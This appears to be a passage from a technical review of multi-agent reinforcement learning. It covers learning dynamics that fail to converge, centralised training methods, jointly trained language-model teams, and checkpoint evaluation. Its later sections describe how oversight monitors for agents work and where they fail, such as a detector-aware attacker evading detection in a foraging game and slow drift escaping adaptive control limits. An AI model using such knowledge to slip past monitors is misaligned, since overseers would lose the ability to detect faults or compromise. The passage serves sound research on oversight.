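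One of their games has three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium, all three choose at random. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the other two at 0.5. In the altered game, player 1 must then stay at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay there in the original game. If player 1 alone moves slightly away from 0.5, then, its rule does not move it back, and the same holds for players 2 and 3. This means the diagonal entries are all zero in the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

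Relaxing the conditions helps, but convergence can be slow. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, in any game that has one. A player can repeat its action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. This is essentially a blind search. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, a random joint action is the equilibrium with probability 1 in 1,024. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that the slowness is unavoidable in general. For some fixed ε, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to guarantee an ε-approximate equilibrium.

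Extrapolating from trends is another possible remedy. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a form of replicator dynamics that does this. It can reach the equilibrium of one four-player game but not of another with the same payoff matrices and equilibrium.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction on information. Its learning rules can use every player's payoffs, but must be continuous, deterministic and without memory. In one two-player game with three actions per player, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole and the space of all strategies does not, so no such rule can have exactly the loop as its long-run behaviour. Some players must cycle, settle somewhere else or leave an equilibrium at which they started.

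This result is weaker than it may sound. A rule that steered everyone towards one chosen equilibrium would count as a failure, because players would abandon the other equilibria. The game is also degenerate, meaning that the loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that works, but someone must first compute an equilibrium, which is probably intractable in large games.

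They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and this version covers some nondegenerate games too. But it rules out only that long-run behaviour coincides with the whole set of approximate equilibria. In those same nondegenerate games, their own construction still leads every player to an exact equilibrium.

### Where learning does settle

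Gradient ascent behaves differently in the matching game than in matching pennies. Both agents' expected reward is ½ + 2xy, so the slopes are 2y and 2x, and each update multiplies x + y by 1 + 2η and x − y by 1 − 2η. The agents therefore end up at one of the two conventions unless x + y is exactly zero at the start.

This is an example of a potential game, which has a single function φ, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. If a team shares one reward, that reward is the potential. When agents improve their choices one at a time, each change raises φ, so in a finite game they must eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium. If agents change simultaneously, they may never settle. For example, if two agents in the matching game start with different choices and each keeps switching to its partner's last choice,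 they swap forever and never match. The two-route traffic game is also a potential game, and its chaos comes from large simultaneous adjustments.

In *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) list several gentler learning rules that avoid the problem and converge in potential games, including a continuous-time model of Q-learning. They also prove that this model converges to a unique equilibrium in any game if every agent explores enough, meaning at a rate above δ(N − 1). Here N is the number of agents, and δ is the most that one agent can change another's reward for a given action by switching its own action.

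Their equilibrium includes the exploration, however, and can be poor. In the matching game δ is 1, so an exploration rate above 1 guarantees convergence, but in the only equilibrium the agents then act at random. Hussain and colleagues also give conditions under which agents that never settle earn more in total than they would at equilibrium.

Other guarantees concern averages. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff the best single action would have earned minus the total the player received. A no-regret method makes the average regret per round shrink to zero. If every player uses one, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in any game, because in the limit no player would have done better on average by always playing one fixed action. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies also approach the set of Nash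 equilibria.

The guarantee applies whether or not the players settle. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) construct a game in which a no-regret method called replicator dynamics closely follows the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos.

The first guarantee of this section to allow for partial observability is recent. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give an algorithm for agents that observe only their own actions, observations and rewards and do not communicate. To avoid non-stationarity, all the agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of episodes while each estimates the value of its actions. Each agent then shifts its policy part of the way towards the actions that looked best. The proof needs the following assumptions:

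- Each agent has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and its observations depend only on that state. The agents affect one another solely through rewards.
- The rewards at every step have a potential, as they do in a team with a shared reward.
- Old information loses its value quickly. Whenever an agent acts and observes, the difference between any two beliefs it might have held shrinks by at least a factor 1 − ρ.
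- Every observation has at least some minimum probability in every state.
- During learning, the agents visit the histories that matter for their best responses often enough.
- All the agents run the same algorithm.

The third assumption allows an agent to act on a short window of recent history. In a ten-step task with ρ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a five-step window limits the error in an agent's estimated total reward to 0.04. The amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, which is an improvement over earlier methods.

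But the first assumption excludes many settings, including two robots pushing the same door, because they share a state. It also excludes teams that exchange messages, because one agent's action becomes another's observation, as in the speaker-listener game. Where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies produced during training is an approximate Nash equilibrium. That policy may not be the last one produced, and the theorem does not identify it.

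### Evaluating one checkpoint

An overseer often judges a system by testing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policies at one moment in training. If the policies are still changing, the results describe only that moment. In the matching-pennies run above, A loses an average of 0.33 per round at step 36 and wins 0.45 per round at step 44, so two evaluators who each tested one of these checkpoints would reach opposite conclusions. Testing several checkpoints would give a better picture, with uneven spacing so that they do not all fall at the same phase of a cycle. If learning is chaotic, even a full record of one training run may be a poor guide to the next, since a tiny difference at the start can lead to a different path.

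Averaging over the whole run avoids the problem of timing but can hide bad periods. In the traffic example, the first route's long-run average share is 60 per cent, which is the equilibrium. But if the road could carry only 70 per cent of the drivers, it would have been overloaded when its share was 73 or 81 per cent. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the average also converges to the equilibrium when the path is chaotic. Sato and colleagues note that average payoffs in their chaotic games equal those at equilibrium, while payoffs at single steps vary more.

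Losing streaks can get longer even as average regret shrinks. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies a form of gradient learning with a fixed step size, in which each player's strategy depends on its accumulated payoffs. In games such as matching pennies, total regret over T rounds grows only like √T, so average regret vanishes and the average strategies converge to the equilibrium. But from some round onwards, at least one player is always choosing a single action with certainty. The proof also implies that there are runs, growing in length in proportion to √T, in which each player repeats a single action and the same player loses every round. An overseer who cares about sustained losses therefore needs to look at the worst stretches as well as the average.

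None of this applies if the operator freezes all the policies before deployment and tests that same joint policy. The operator is then evaluating the policies that will run, although the test conditions may still differ from those in deployment. Most current teams of language-model agents are in this position.

Freezing only some of the agents is not enough. At step 44, when A appears to be winning comfortably, it chooses 0 only 15 per cent of the time. If the operator froze A at that step while B kept learning, B would eventually choose 0 every time, and A would lose an average of 0.70 per round.

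## How far do better training methods remove the problem?

Because joint learning may never settle by itself, designers often change how they train the agents. The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams. Pooling the agents' information during training, usually in a simulator, makes some values easier to learn. But a deployed agent still has to choose without knowing what its partners observe or are about to do.

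### A critic with the joint view

Many of these methods train an actor and a critic. The actor is an agent's policy, and the critic is a separate network that estimates the return from an action. With a centralised critic, training repeats four steps:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its own observations.
2. The training program records everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
3. It adjusts the critic to predict the return from that combination of observations and actions.
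4. It adjusts each actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. The actor's own input doesn't change.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designer can discard the critic once training ends, because only the actors choose actions.

An early and influential version is MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced. Agent i's critic is a function Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where a₁ to a_N are the actions of all N agents and x contains at least all their observations. Training reduces the squared difference between Qᵢ and the target

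y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward and x′ is the joint information at the next step. Qᵢ′ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, and each aⱼ′ is the action that a similar copy of agent j's policy would choose at that step.

The critic helps because the next state depends on the agents' actions, not on the policies that produced them. When one robot's partner stops pushing the heavy door, an independent learner has to lower the value it gives to pushing. A centralised critic has separate values for "both push" and "only one pushes", and the immediate results of those combinations stay the same. The value of a joint action can still change if the other agents will behave differently later, because the critic's target uses actions aⱼ′ that come from their policies.

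The matching game has no later step, so the critic's four values stay fixed at 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch. But agent A still can't see B's choice, so A's policy update averages these values over B's current choice probabilities. If B's probability of choosing 0 falls from 0.9 to 0.2, A's best choice still switches from 0 to 1, as it does for an independent learner.

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the critics use histories and have learned the correct values, centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy update. A centralised critic therefore can't fix the coordination failures of independent learners, and it makes the updates noisier. Suppose A chooses 0 and B does so with probability 0.9. A decentralised critic always gives A's choice a value of 0.9, while a centralised critic gives it a value of 1 in 90% of rounds and 0 in the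 rest. But the decentralised critic has to relearn its value whenever B changes. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between more accurate values and noisier policy updates, and suggests that neither kind of critic will be better in every case.

The noise gets worse in larger teams. Lowe and colleagues consider a matching game in which N agents earn a reward only if they all make the same choice. They state that, if every agent starts by choosing at random, the probability that one round moves the policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5ᴺ. The true slope is zero when the agents choose exactly at random, so the result needs a slight initial bias towards one choice. With that bias, ten agents get a useful update in about one round in 1,000. A centralised critic doesn't help here, because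 its value for a joint action is just that round's reward.

MADDPG's formula lets the value depend on the joint action in any way, but the networks are limited by the inputs they receive. Amato notes that the original policies use only the latest observation, so they could not represent the rule "open the door after two matching sounds" in the tiger problem. Lowe and colleagues say that the method also works for policies with memory.

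Some later critics receive the global state but no histories. Lyu and colleagues prove that this can bias the policy updates without limit. In the tiger problem, such a critic would assign the same value to listening whether the agents had heard nothing or had already listened several times, so it could not represent how much the next sound would help. Lyu and colleagues advise against state-only critics when agents must gather information, and recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories. In their experiments, the choice of critic made little difference on most tasks. They point out that popular benchmarks often involve little partial observability, which hides the bias.

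MADDPG is now mostly of historical interest. According to Amato, newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, but the centralised critic is still in use, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes.

### One team value from many individual values

A team with a shared reward could instead learn one value, Q_tot, for each joint action and pick the best. But ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, and a deployed agent doesn't know the others' histories anyway. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, therefore build Q_tot from individual values, each of which depends on one agent's history and action. A mixing network combines them under the condition

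∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

Raising an agent's individual value can therefore never lower the team's value. If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, their joint action has the highest Q_tot, so the ten agents need to compare only 50 individual values. The mixing network satisfies the condition because its weights are never negative. Another network sets those weights from the global state during training, and the deployed agents need neither network.

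An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the individual values. Rashid and colleagues compared it with QMIX in a game where one agent first chooses between two tables of rewards. The first table always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of individual values fits the second table. VDN estimated the second table's best outcome at about 6.5, so the agents chose the first table and got 7. QMIX can represent the second table exactly, because switching to B never lowers the reward.

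QMIX can't represent the matching game. If A's individual value is higher for 0 than for 1, Q_tot must be at least as high when A chooses 0 as when A chooses 1, whatever B chooses. But A should choose 1 when B chooses 1. More generally, QMIX can't exactly represent a case in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

An inexact value can still lead to a good choice. If the four combinations are equally common in training, one of QMIX's closest fits assigns a value of 1 to both agents choosing 0 and ⅓ to the other three combinations, so the agents always match. An equally close fit assigns ⅔ to three combinations, one of which is a mismatch. VDN's closest fit assigns ½ to all four, so the agents have no reason to prefer any action.

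These methods are also hard to scale. Hu and colleagues explain that a centralised critic's input becomes very large in big teams. They also warn that centralised methods usually assume a fixed set of agents and often struggle when the team or its observations change at deployment. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, still list scaling as an open problem in the field.

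### What other remedies assume

Corrections to replayed experience need information about how the other agents behaved when the experience was stored. One method, from Foerster and colleagues, saves the probability of the other agents' actions with each record. When training reuses a record, it multiplies the record's influence by the current probability divided by the old one. Suppose agent B used to choose 0 with probability 0.9 and now chooses it with probability 0.2. A record of B choosing 0 gets a weight of 0.22, and a record of B choosing 1 gets a weight of 8. The weighted averages are correct, but a few rare records can dominate them. The method assumes access to the other agents' old and new policies, and under partial observability the weights are only approximate. The alternative that gives each network the exploration rate and training iteration needs only those two numbers.

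*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists some simpler measures. Designers can switch replay off, keep only recent records, or train all the agents on records from the same period. The last option requires a common clock for the agents' records, and the first two lose some of the benefits of replay.

These corrections deal with changes in the agents, but replay can also fail when an operator changes the reward, even under centralised training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model with fixed weights to turn an operator's instructions into an additional reward for a QMIX team. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the team succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time without the additional reward. When the weights in the additional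 reward changed freely during training, success fell to 15.2 per cent, even though that reward was only about 5 per cent as large as the main one. Smoothing the changes raised success to 86.7 per cent. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to stored records whose rewards reflected earlier instructions. An overseer who revises a team's objective during training could therefore cause a failure even if the new objective is sensible.

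An agent without access to the other agents' policies can try to model them. In Lowe and colleagues' method, each agent trains a separate network for each other agent, which predicts the other agent's action from the other agent's observation. The critic's target uses these predictions. This assumes that the learner can see the others' observations and actions during training. Hyper Q-learning, an older method that Foerster and colleagues describe, infers the others' policies from their behaviour and adds the estimate to the agent's own state. If the estimate is accurate, the agent faces a stationary problem, though a much larger one.

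Communication reduces partial observability directly, but it requires a channel that still works after deployment. Rashid and colleagues contrast QMIX with CommNet and BiCNet, whose agents exchange information while they act. Communication doesn't remove non-stationarity, because a sender that is still learning can change what its messages mean, as the speaker did in the earlier game.

Designers can also make agents learn at different times or speeds, so that each one faces partners that change more slowly. HATRPO and HAPPO, which Hu and colleagues review, update agents one after another and adjust each update for the changes that teammates have just made. Updating in sequence requires a coordinator to set the order and pass on those changes, and it uses data less efficiently in large teams. It also doesn't guarantee that learning settles. In matching pennies, for example, players who take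 turns updating keep circling the equilibrium.

### A comparison on charging stations

Centralised training had a large advantage in a comparison presented at a conference in July 2026, although the study's design makes the cause hard to isolate. In *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) simulated six electric-vehicle charging stations in a city. When a driver asked to charge, each station accepted or rejected the request using local information such as its queue and the car's distance. QMIX, which is trained centrally, accepted 94.0 per cent of requests, while independent Q-learning accepted 72.4 per cent. Acceptance rates also varied less between stations under QMIX, from 93.5 to 94.7 per cent, compared with 65.7 to 77.2 per cent under independent Q-learning.

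Moumni and colleagues trained each method for 200 episodes with five random seeds, all on one simulated network. With five pairs of results, the lowest p-value their statistical test could give was 0.0625, which is what they got. They also averaged the acceptance rates over all of training. QMIX levelled off within about 25 episodes and the independent learners were slower, so part of the gap reflects speed of learning.

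The two systems differed in more than their access to joint information. The independent learners kept tables of values, while QMIX used neural networks whose weights all six stations shared, and the two systems used different discount factors. The independent learners also exchanged some experience and received a bonus for balancing the load, and both additions seemed to hurt their performance. Without either addition, they averaged a reward of 0.584 per decision, against 0.809 for QMIX without the bonus, but this test used one seed and 50 episodes.

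Every accepted car charged successfully under both methods, so much of the task may have been learning to accept cars more often, which needs little coordination. The study shows that this QMIX system beat this baseline, but a comparison with independent neural-network learners would have better tested whether centralised training was the reason.

### Training teams of language models together

Most deployed teams of language-model agents have fixed weights, but since 2025 several groups have trained such teams by reinforcement learning. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained two models to debate over three turns. Each model answers a question, then revises its answer after reading the other's. A verifier, also a trained model, scores each answer by estimating whether it is correct. The reward for an answer combines its own score with the average score of both agents' later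 answers, so an agent benefits if its answer helps the other agent.

Park and colleagues also use a simplified game to explain why they train the models together. An agent whose partner followed a fixed policy learned to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70 per cent of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more.

After training on questions about whether one statement follows from another, three agents raised their accuracy on school mathematics from 67.7 to 72.0 per cent over three turns of debate. The accuracy of untrained models fell from 67.7 to 64.0 per cent. In a separate test, trained models were no better than untrained ones when they answered alone, so the improvement probably came from how they used one another's answers. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every agent could read the whole debate, so the experiments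 provide little evidence about partial observability.

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with different roles. In a coding team, one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it. Each agent receives a team reward and a reward for its own part. The team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward depends on whether a program known to be correct passes the tester's tests.

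Standard training made some of these teams worse. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. In a team, each prompt includes earlier messages, so answers from different conversations soon respond to different prompts and can't be fairly compared with their average. On one set of contest programming problems, training lowered an 8-billion-parameter team's score from 17.6 to 10.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues instead compared only four answers sampled from the same agent at the same turn, and the team reached 18.1 per cent, barely above its untrained level. But in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the same method raised success from 16 to 98 per cent when each role had its own weights.

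In a path-planning task with a smaller model, two agents trained together succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for agents trained separately and then combined. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the jointly trained policies between the two roles, success fell to 6 per cent. The swap shows that the policies had specialised, but not how well either would work with a new partner trained for the other role.

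*MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains a designer, which writes a program that sets up a team for each question, and an executor, which acts as the team's members. The designer writes four designs, and the executor runs each one four times. A design's credit depends on its average result compared with the other designs, while a run's credit depends on its result compared with all 16 runs. If one design works three times out of four and the others work once each, the designer gains credit for the better design, but the executor loses credit for that design's one failed run.

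Each role is part of the other's environment, so training alternates between 30 steps on the executor's data and 30 steps on the designer's. In the main experiments, though, both roles use the same weights, so training one also changes the other and neither ever has a fixed partner. The paper reports gains of up to 21.7 per cent over other methods on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Some of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when imitating examples from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 27.2 per cent as a single agent to 32.2 per cent.

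Errors in the reward can also make training unstable. In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train two models that answer a question, criticise each other's answers and then rewrite their own. Each earns a reward for its final answer and for the improvement in its partner's. Suppose three answers score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a fourth receives 10 by mistake. The average is then about 2.9, so the three ordinary answers fall below it and count as poor. Li and colleagues replace the average with an estimate that gives outliers less weight, and report steadier training and better results.

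*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents by revising their written instructions, without changing their weights. After a batch of episodes, a central language model reads the full record and assesses each agent's contribution in writing. Further language-model calls use these assessments to write new instructions, and each agent then acts on its instructions and its own observations. New instructions change an agent's policy, so this kind of training makes the environment non-stationary for the other agents even though no weights change.

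Pistonball is a game in which pistons must move a ball together, though each sees only a narrow part of the scene. A team of 20 pistons scored 22.9 after five rounds of revision, compared with 14.3 for the best rival method. On a question-answering benchmark, the lead was only about one percentage point, 60.2 against 59.1 per cent. A revision can help even if the reasoning behind it is mistaken, so better scores don't prove that the written assessments are right about who contributed what.

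### What an overseer can keep from training

Centralised training produces records that overseers often lack. MADDPG's replay memory stores the joint information before and after each step, with every agent's action and reward. Foerster and colleagues' correction adds each action's probability to this record. If the designer also saves checkpoints and the simulator, an overseer can rerun an episode with one agent's action changed. Counterfactual baselines estimate something close to this during training.

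After deployment, each agent needs only its own history, so these methods don't require anyone to keep collecting this information. An operator who wants the joint view has to log every agent's observations and actions and align them by time, which may be impossible if different organisations run the agents.

A saved critic would be useful only while the agents kept acting as they did at the end of training, because its value estimates depend on that behavior. If the operator freezes all the policies and the environment stays the same, the critic can still estimate the return from a joint action, provided it receives the same joint information as before. If the agents keep learning, its estimates gradually go out of date, and so does the baseline of any monitor that checks whether a teammate is behaving as it did in training.

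## Can a monitor tell ordinary learning from a fault?

A monitor that compares an agent with its own past behaviour can detect that the agent has changed, but the overseer also needs to know why. The agent may have learned, either from its own exploration or in response to a partner. The environment's rules or rewards may have changed. Or the agent may be faulty or compromised, for example because a sensor has broken or somebody else now controls it. These causes can also combine, since agents that are still learning will adapt to a new rule or a faulty partner.

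If the operator has frozen all the policies, learning cannot explain a change in behavior. Most detectors that researchers have tested so far rely on the policies being frozen.

### One score, several causes

Many monitors use a normality score, which measures how well an agent's actions fit a prediction of its normal behaviour. One common choice is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the action that the agent took. Suppose a monitor of the matching game predicts that agent B will choose 0 with probability 0.9. A choice of 0 then scores 0.105 and a choice of 1 scores 2.303, so a higher score means a more surprising choice. If B behaves as predicted, the average score is

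0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.33

If B starts to choose 0 only half the time, the average becomes

0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 ≈ 1.20

B might have moved to 0.5 because its partner had become less predictable, because the operator had changed the rewards, or because a fault made it choose at random. The average score is 1.20 in every case, so collecting more data would estimate the average more precisely but would not help identify the cause.

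A fault can also lower the score. If B gets stuck on 0, the average falls to about 0.11, and a monitor that looks only for high scores will never raise an alarm.

One surprising choice is weak evidence, since B normally makes one every ten rounds. Monitors therefore accumulate evidence over many rounds, often with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method. It measures how far each score lies above the normal average, in standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, each choice of 1 adds 2.5 to the total and each choice of 0 subtracts about 0.83. The total keeps returning to zero while B behaves normally. If B chooses at random, the total rises by about 0.83 per round on average and passes a threshold of 10 after about 12 rounds. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection.

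The overseer needs other evidence to find the cause. Saved policies can show whether B or the rules changed. If the overseer also has B's training records, it could repeat B's updates from an earlier checkpoint and see whether they lead to B's present policy. If they do, B probably changed by learning, but it may have learned from false observations or rewards. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to tell legitimate learning from changes caused by an attacker as one of the field's open questions.

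Some faults don't affect the score. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) consider a machine with a weakened motor that its current task hardly uses. If the task never uses the motor, the data look the same as they would with a sound motor, so passive monitoring can't reveal the problem. Their method makes the machine perform short test movements before it receives its next task. They study a single controller. In a team that is still learning, the other agents would also learn from the test movements.

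### Alarms from the team's rewards

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect an environment shift while two agents were still learning. Their task resembles the speaker-listener game, except that the listener sees the positions of several landmarks and has to move to the one whose colour the speaker has seen. The team's reward depends on how close the listener gets to that landmark.

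The agents trained with MADDPG for 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each, and the shift came at episode 20,000. In one scenario, the reward changed so that the landmark farthest from the original goal became the target. In the other, the landmarks changed colour, for example from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, so the agents' old code might no longer work. Each scenario had three runs with different random seeds.

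The monitor received only the team's return from each episode. All three detectors used the same statistical test, which compares the ten latest values with a sample of slightly earlier ones. The settings were strict, so the two sets of values had to be almost completely separate to trigger an alarm. The detectors differed in what they passed to the test:

- One used the raw returns.
- Another used smoothed returns, each an average over the last eight episodes.
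- The third, called Patterns of Past Rewards or PPR, used a running measure of how sharply the smoothed return was changing from one episode to the next.

For the change of reward, the averages over three runs were:

| Detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the shift | Repeated alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed returns | 103.7 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
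| PPR | 250.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 |

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity and stability. The detector with smoothed returns was the fastest, but it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes even before anything had shifted. Random alarms at the same rate would have come within about 67 episodes after the shift on average, so the detector's delay of 104 episodes is no evidence that it detected the shift.

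The evidence for PPR is stronger. It raised an alarm about once every 1,900 episodes before the shift, so its delay of 251 episodes is much shorter than expected by chance, although the delay varied a lot between runs. But it raised about as many alarms after the shift as before. In a typical run, the overseer would have received about 23 alarms, with no way to tell which one was the first to detect the shift.

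The change of colours gave similar results. PPR took 262 episodes to detect the shift, with about 8 alarms before it and 10 repeated alarms afterwards. The detector with smoothed returns took 52 episodes, but raised about 300 alarms before the shift and about 300 after it. The detector with raw returns again detected the shift in only one run, after 4,178 episodes.

PPR was also sensitive to its settings. When Saberi Khomami and Vassileva gave recent changes less weight, the delay in detecting the colour change fell to 142 episodes, but the alarms before the shift rose from 8 to 44. When they used only the latest change, PPR missed the shift in all three runs. They compared these settings on the same runs that supplied the main colour-change results, which may make PPR look better than it is, though the runs for the reward change used other seeds.

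The agents were learning throughout, so ordinary learning may have caused some of the alarms before the shift. The study didn't include a faulty agent, and a monitor that receives only the team's return could not have identified one.

Even a correct alarm may concern a change that does little harm. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a monitor on programs that play the Atari game Seaquest. The monitor recorded the normal ranges of various statistics and raised an alarm when a run went outside them. Among test cases that involved a change, it raised an alarm in 97 per cent of the 295 in which the program failed, but also in 73 per cent of the 705 in which the program kept at least half its performance. Only about 36 per cent of the alarms across both groups therefore pointed to a failure. For a simpler alarm based only on the program's count of successes, about 73 per cent of alarms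 would have been right, but it caught only 65 per cent of the failures.

### Agents that monitor one another

To find out which agent has changed, a monitor has to follow each one separately. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave this job to the agents themselves. Each agent must be able to see or infer what a teammate does, but not what the teammate observes. From its own observations, it predicts the probability of each action the teammate might take next, using a neural network with a memory. The score for the teammate's actual action is

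ln(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action)

The agent averages these scores over recent steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. If two actions have predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the more likely one scores 0 and the other scores −2.20. If both probabilities are 0.5, both actions score 0. So dividing by the highest probability keeps an uncertain prediction from counting against the teammate.

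Kazari, Shereen and Dán tested the method on StarCraft battles, a pursuit game and a foraging game, in which an attacker interfered with one agent's actions or observations. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.979 and 1 when the attacker directly changed the agent's actions, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when it changed the observations. In the larger StarCraft battles, which lasted up to 150 steps, the method detected several of the attacks in fewer than ten steps on average.

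In the foraging game, an attacker that knew how the detector worked could do as much damage as the strongest attack, yet the detector caught it only about 20 per cent of the time. The agents' observations may have been too loosely related for them to predict one another well, or the task may have required such exact cooperation that even a small deviation was harmful.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) presents a newer version that handles continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to its joints. The detector predicts a bell curve over the d numbers that make up an action. The score is minus half the squared distance between the action and the predicted average, relative to the predicted spread. As long as the predictions are right, this score has an average of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, however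 much normal behaviour varies with the situation, so CUSUM can look for a shift from a constant average. In a walking task with d = 4, the measured average was −2.01, close to the theoretical −2. The detector keeps one CUSUM total for scores that are too low and another for those that are too high, so it could also catch an agent that had become unusually predictable.

The AUC was at least 0.993 in all four simulated tasks against the most damaging attack, but ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 against an attack that altered each action only slightly. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In a pursuit game, however, the AUC was only 0.84 when one agent acted randomly, even though this reduced the team's reward by 33.7 points, almost as much as the 36.9 points lost to the most damaging attack.

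Both versions assume a known normal policy. Kazari, Shereen and Dán first trained the teams, then fixed the agents' policies and trained the predictors on thousands of ordinary episodes. The earlier paper explains that the policies then "can be considered unchanged". If the agents kept learning, correct behaviour would start to look abnormal. If an action is a single number and its average moves by one predicted standard deviation, the expected score falls from −0.5 to −1, whether learning or a fault caused the change.

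A monitor could instead compare each agent with its peers at the same moment. If learning changes all the agents in similar ways, an agent that departs from the group still stands out. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tried this on simulated traffic lights. Its detector summarised how each light behaved and how it used information from its neighbours, then looked for outliers. The lights weren't learning at the time, so the experiment didn't test whether peer comparison works while agents learn.

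The results depended heavily on the type of fault. When ten lights on a grid of 100 were stuck on one signal phase, the detector's AUC was 0.982. It averaged only 0.57 with inverted sensor readings and 0.54 with noisy ones. On a grid of 25 lights, it averaged 0.58 over all the faults. Ranking the lights by reward was no better than chance, perhaps because congestion spreads, so a problem at one junction can lower the reward at another.

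Murimi also gave the detector the true share of faulty agents, which a real overseer wouldn't know. Even then, when ten of the 100 lights were stuck, two or three of the ten that the detector flagged were healthy. Peer comparison also needs a group of agents that do similar work. In the matching game each agent has only one peer, so a difference between the two doesn't show which is abnormal.

### A fixed or a moving baseline

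The standard mathematical model of change detection assumes that observations come from one fixed distribution until the change. According to *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024), the model also assumes that the decision-maker knows this distribution in advance. When agents are learning, the distribution changes even before a fault occurs.

The overseer can keep the baseline fixed, so that it gradually becomes outdated, or keep updating it. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) analyses this choice using control charts, a manufacturing tool that triggers an alarm when a measurement moves too many standard deviations from normal. If the chart's limits are fixed, a legitimate shift beyond them triggers a false alarm with probability approaching 1. If the limits follow the agents' recent behaviour, these false alarms become rarer,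 but an agent that deteriorates slowly enough escapes detection.

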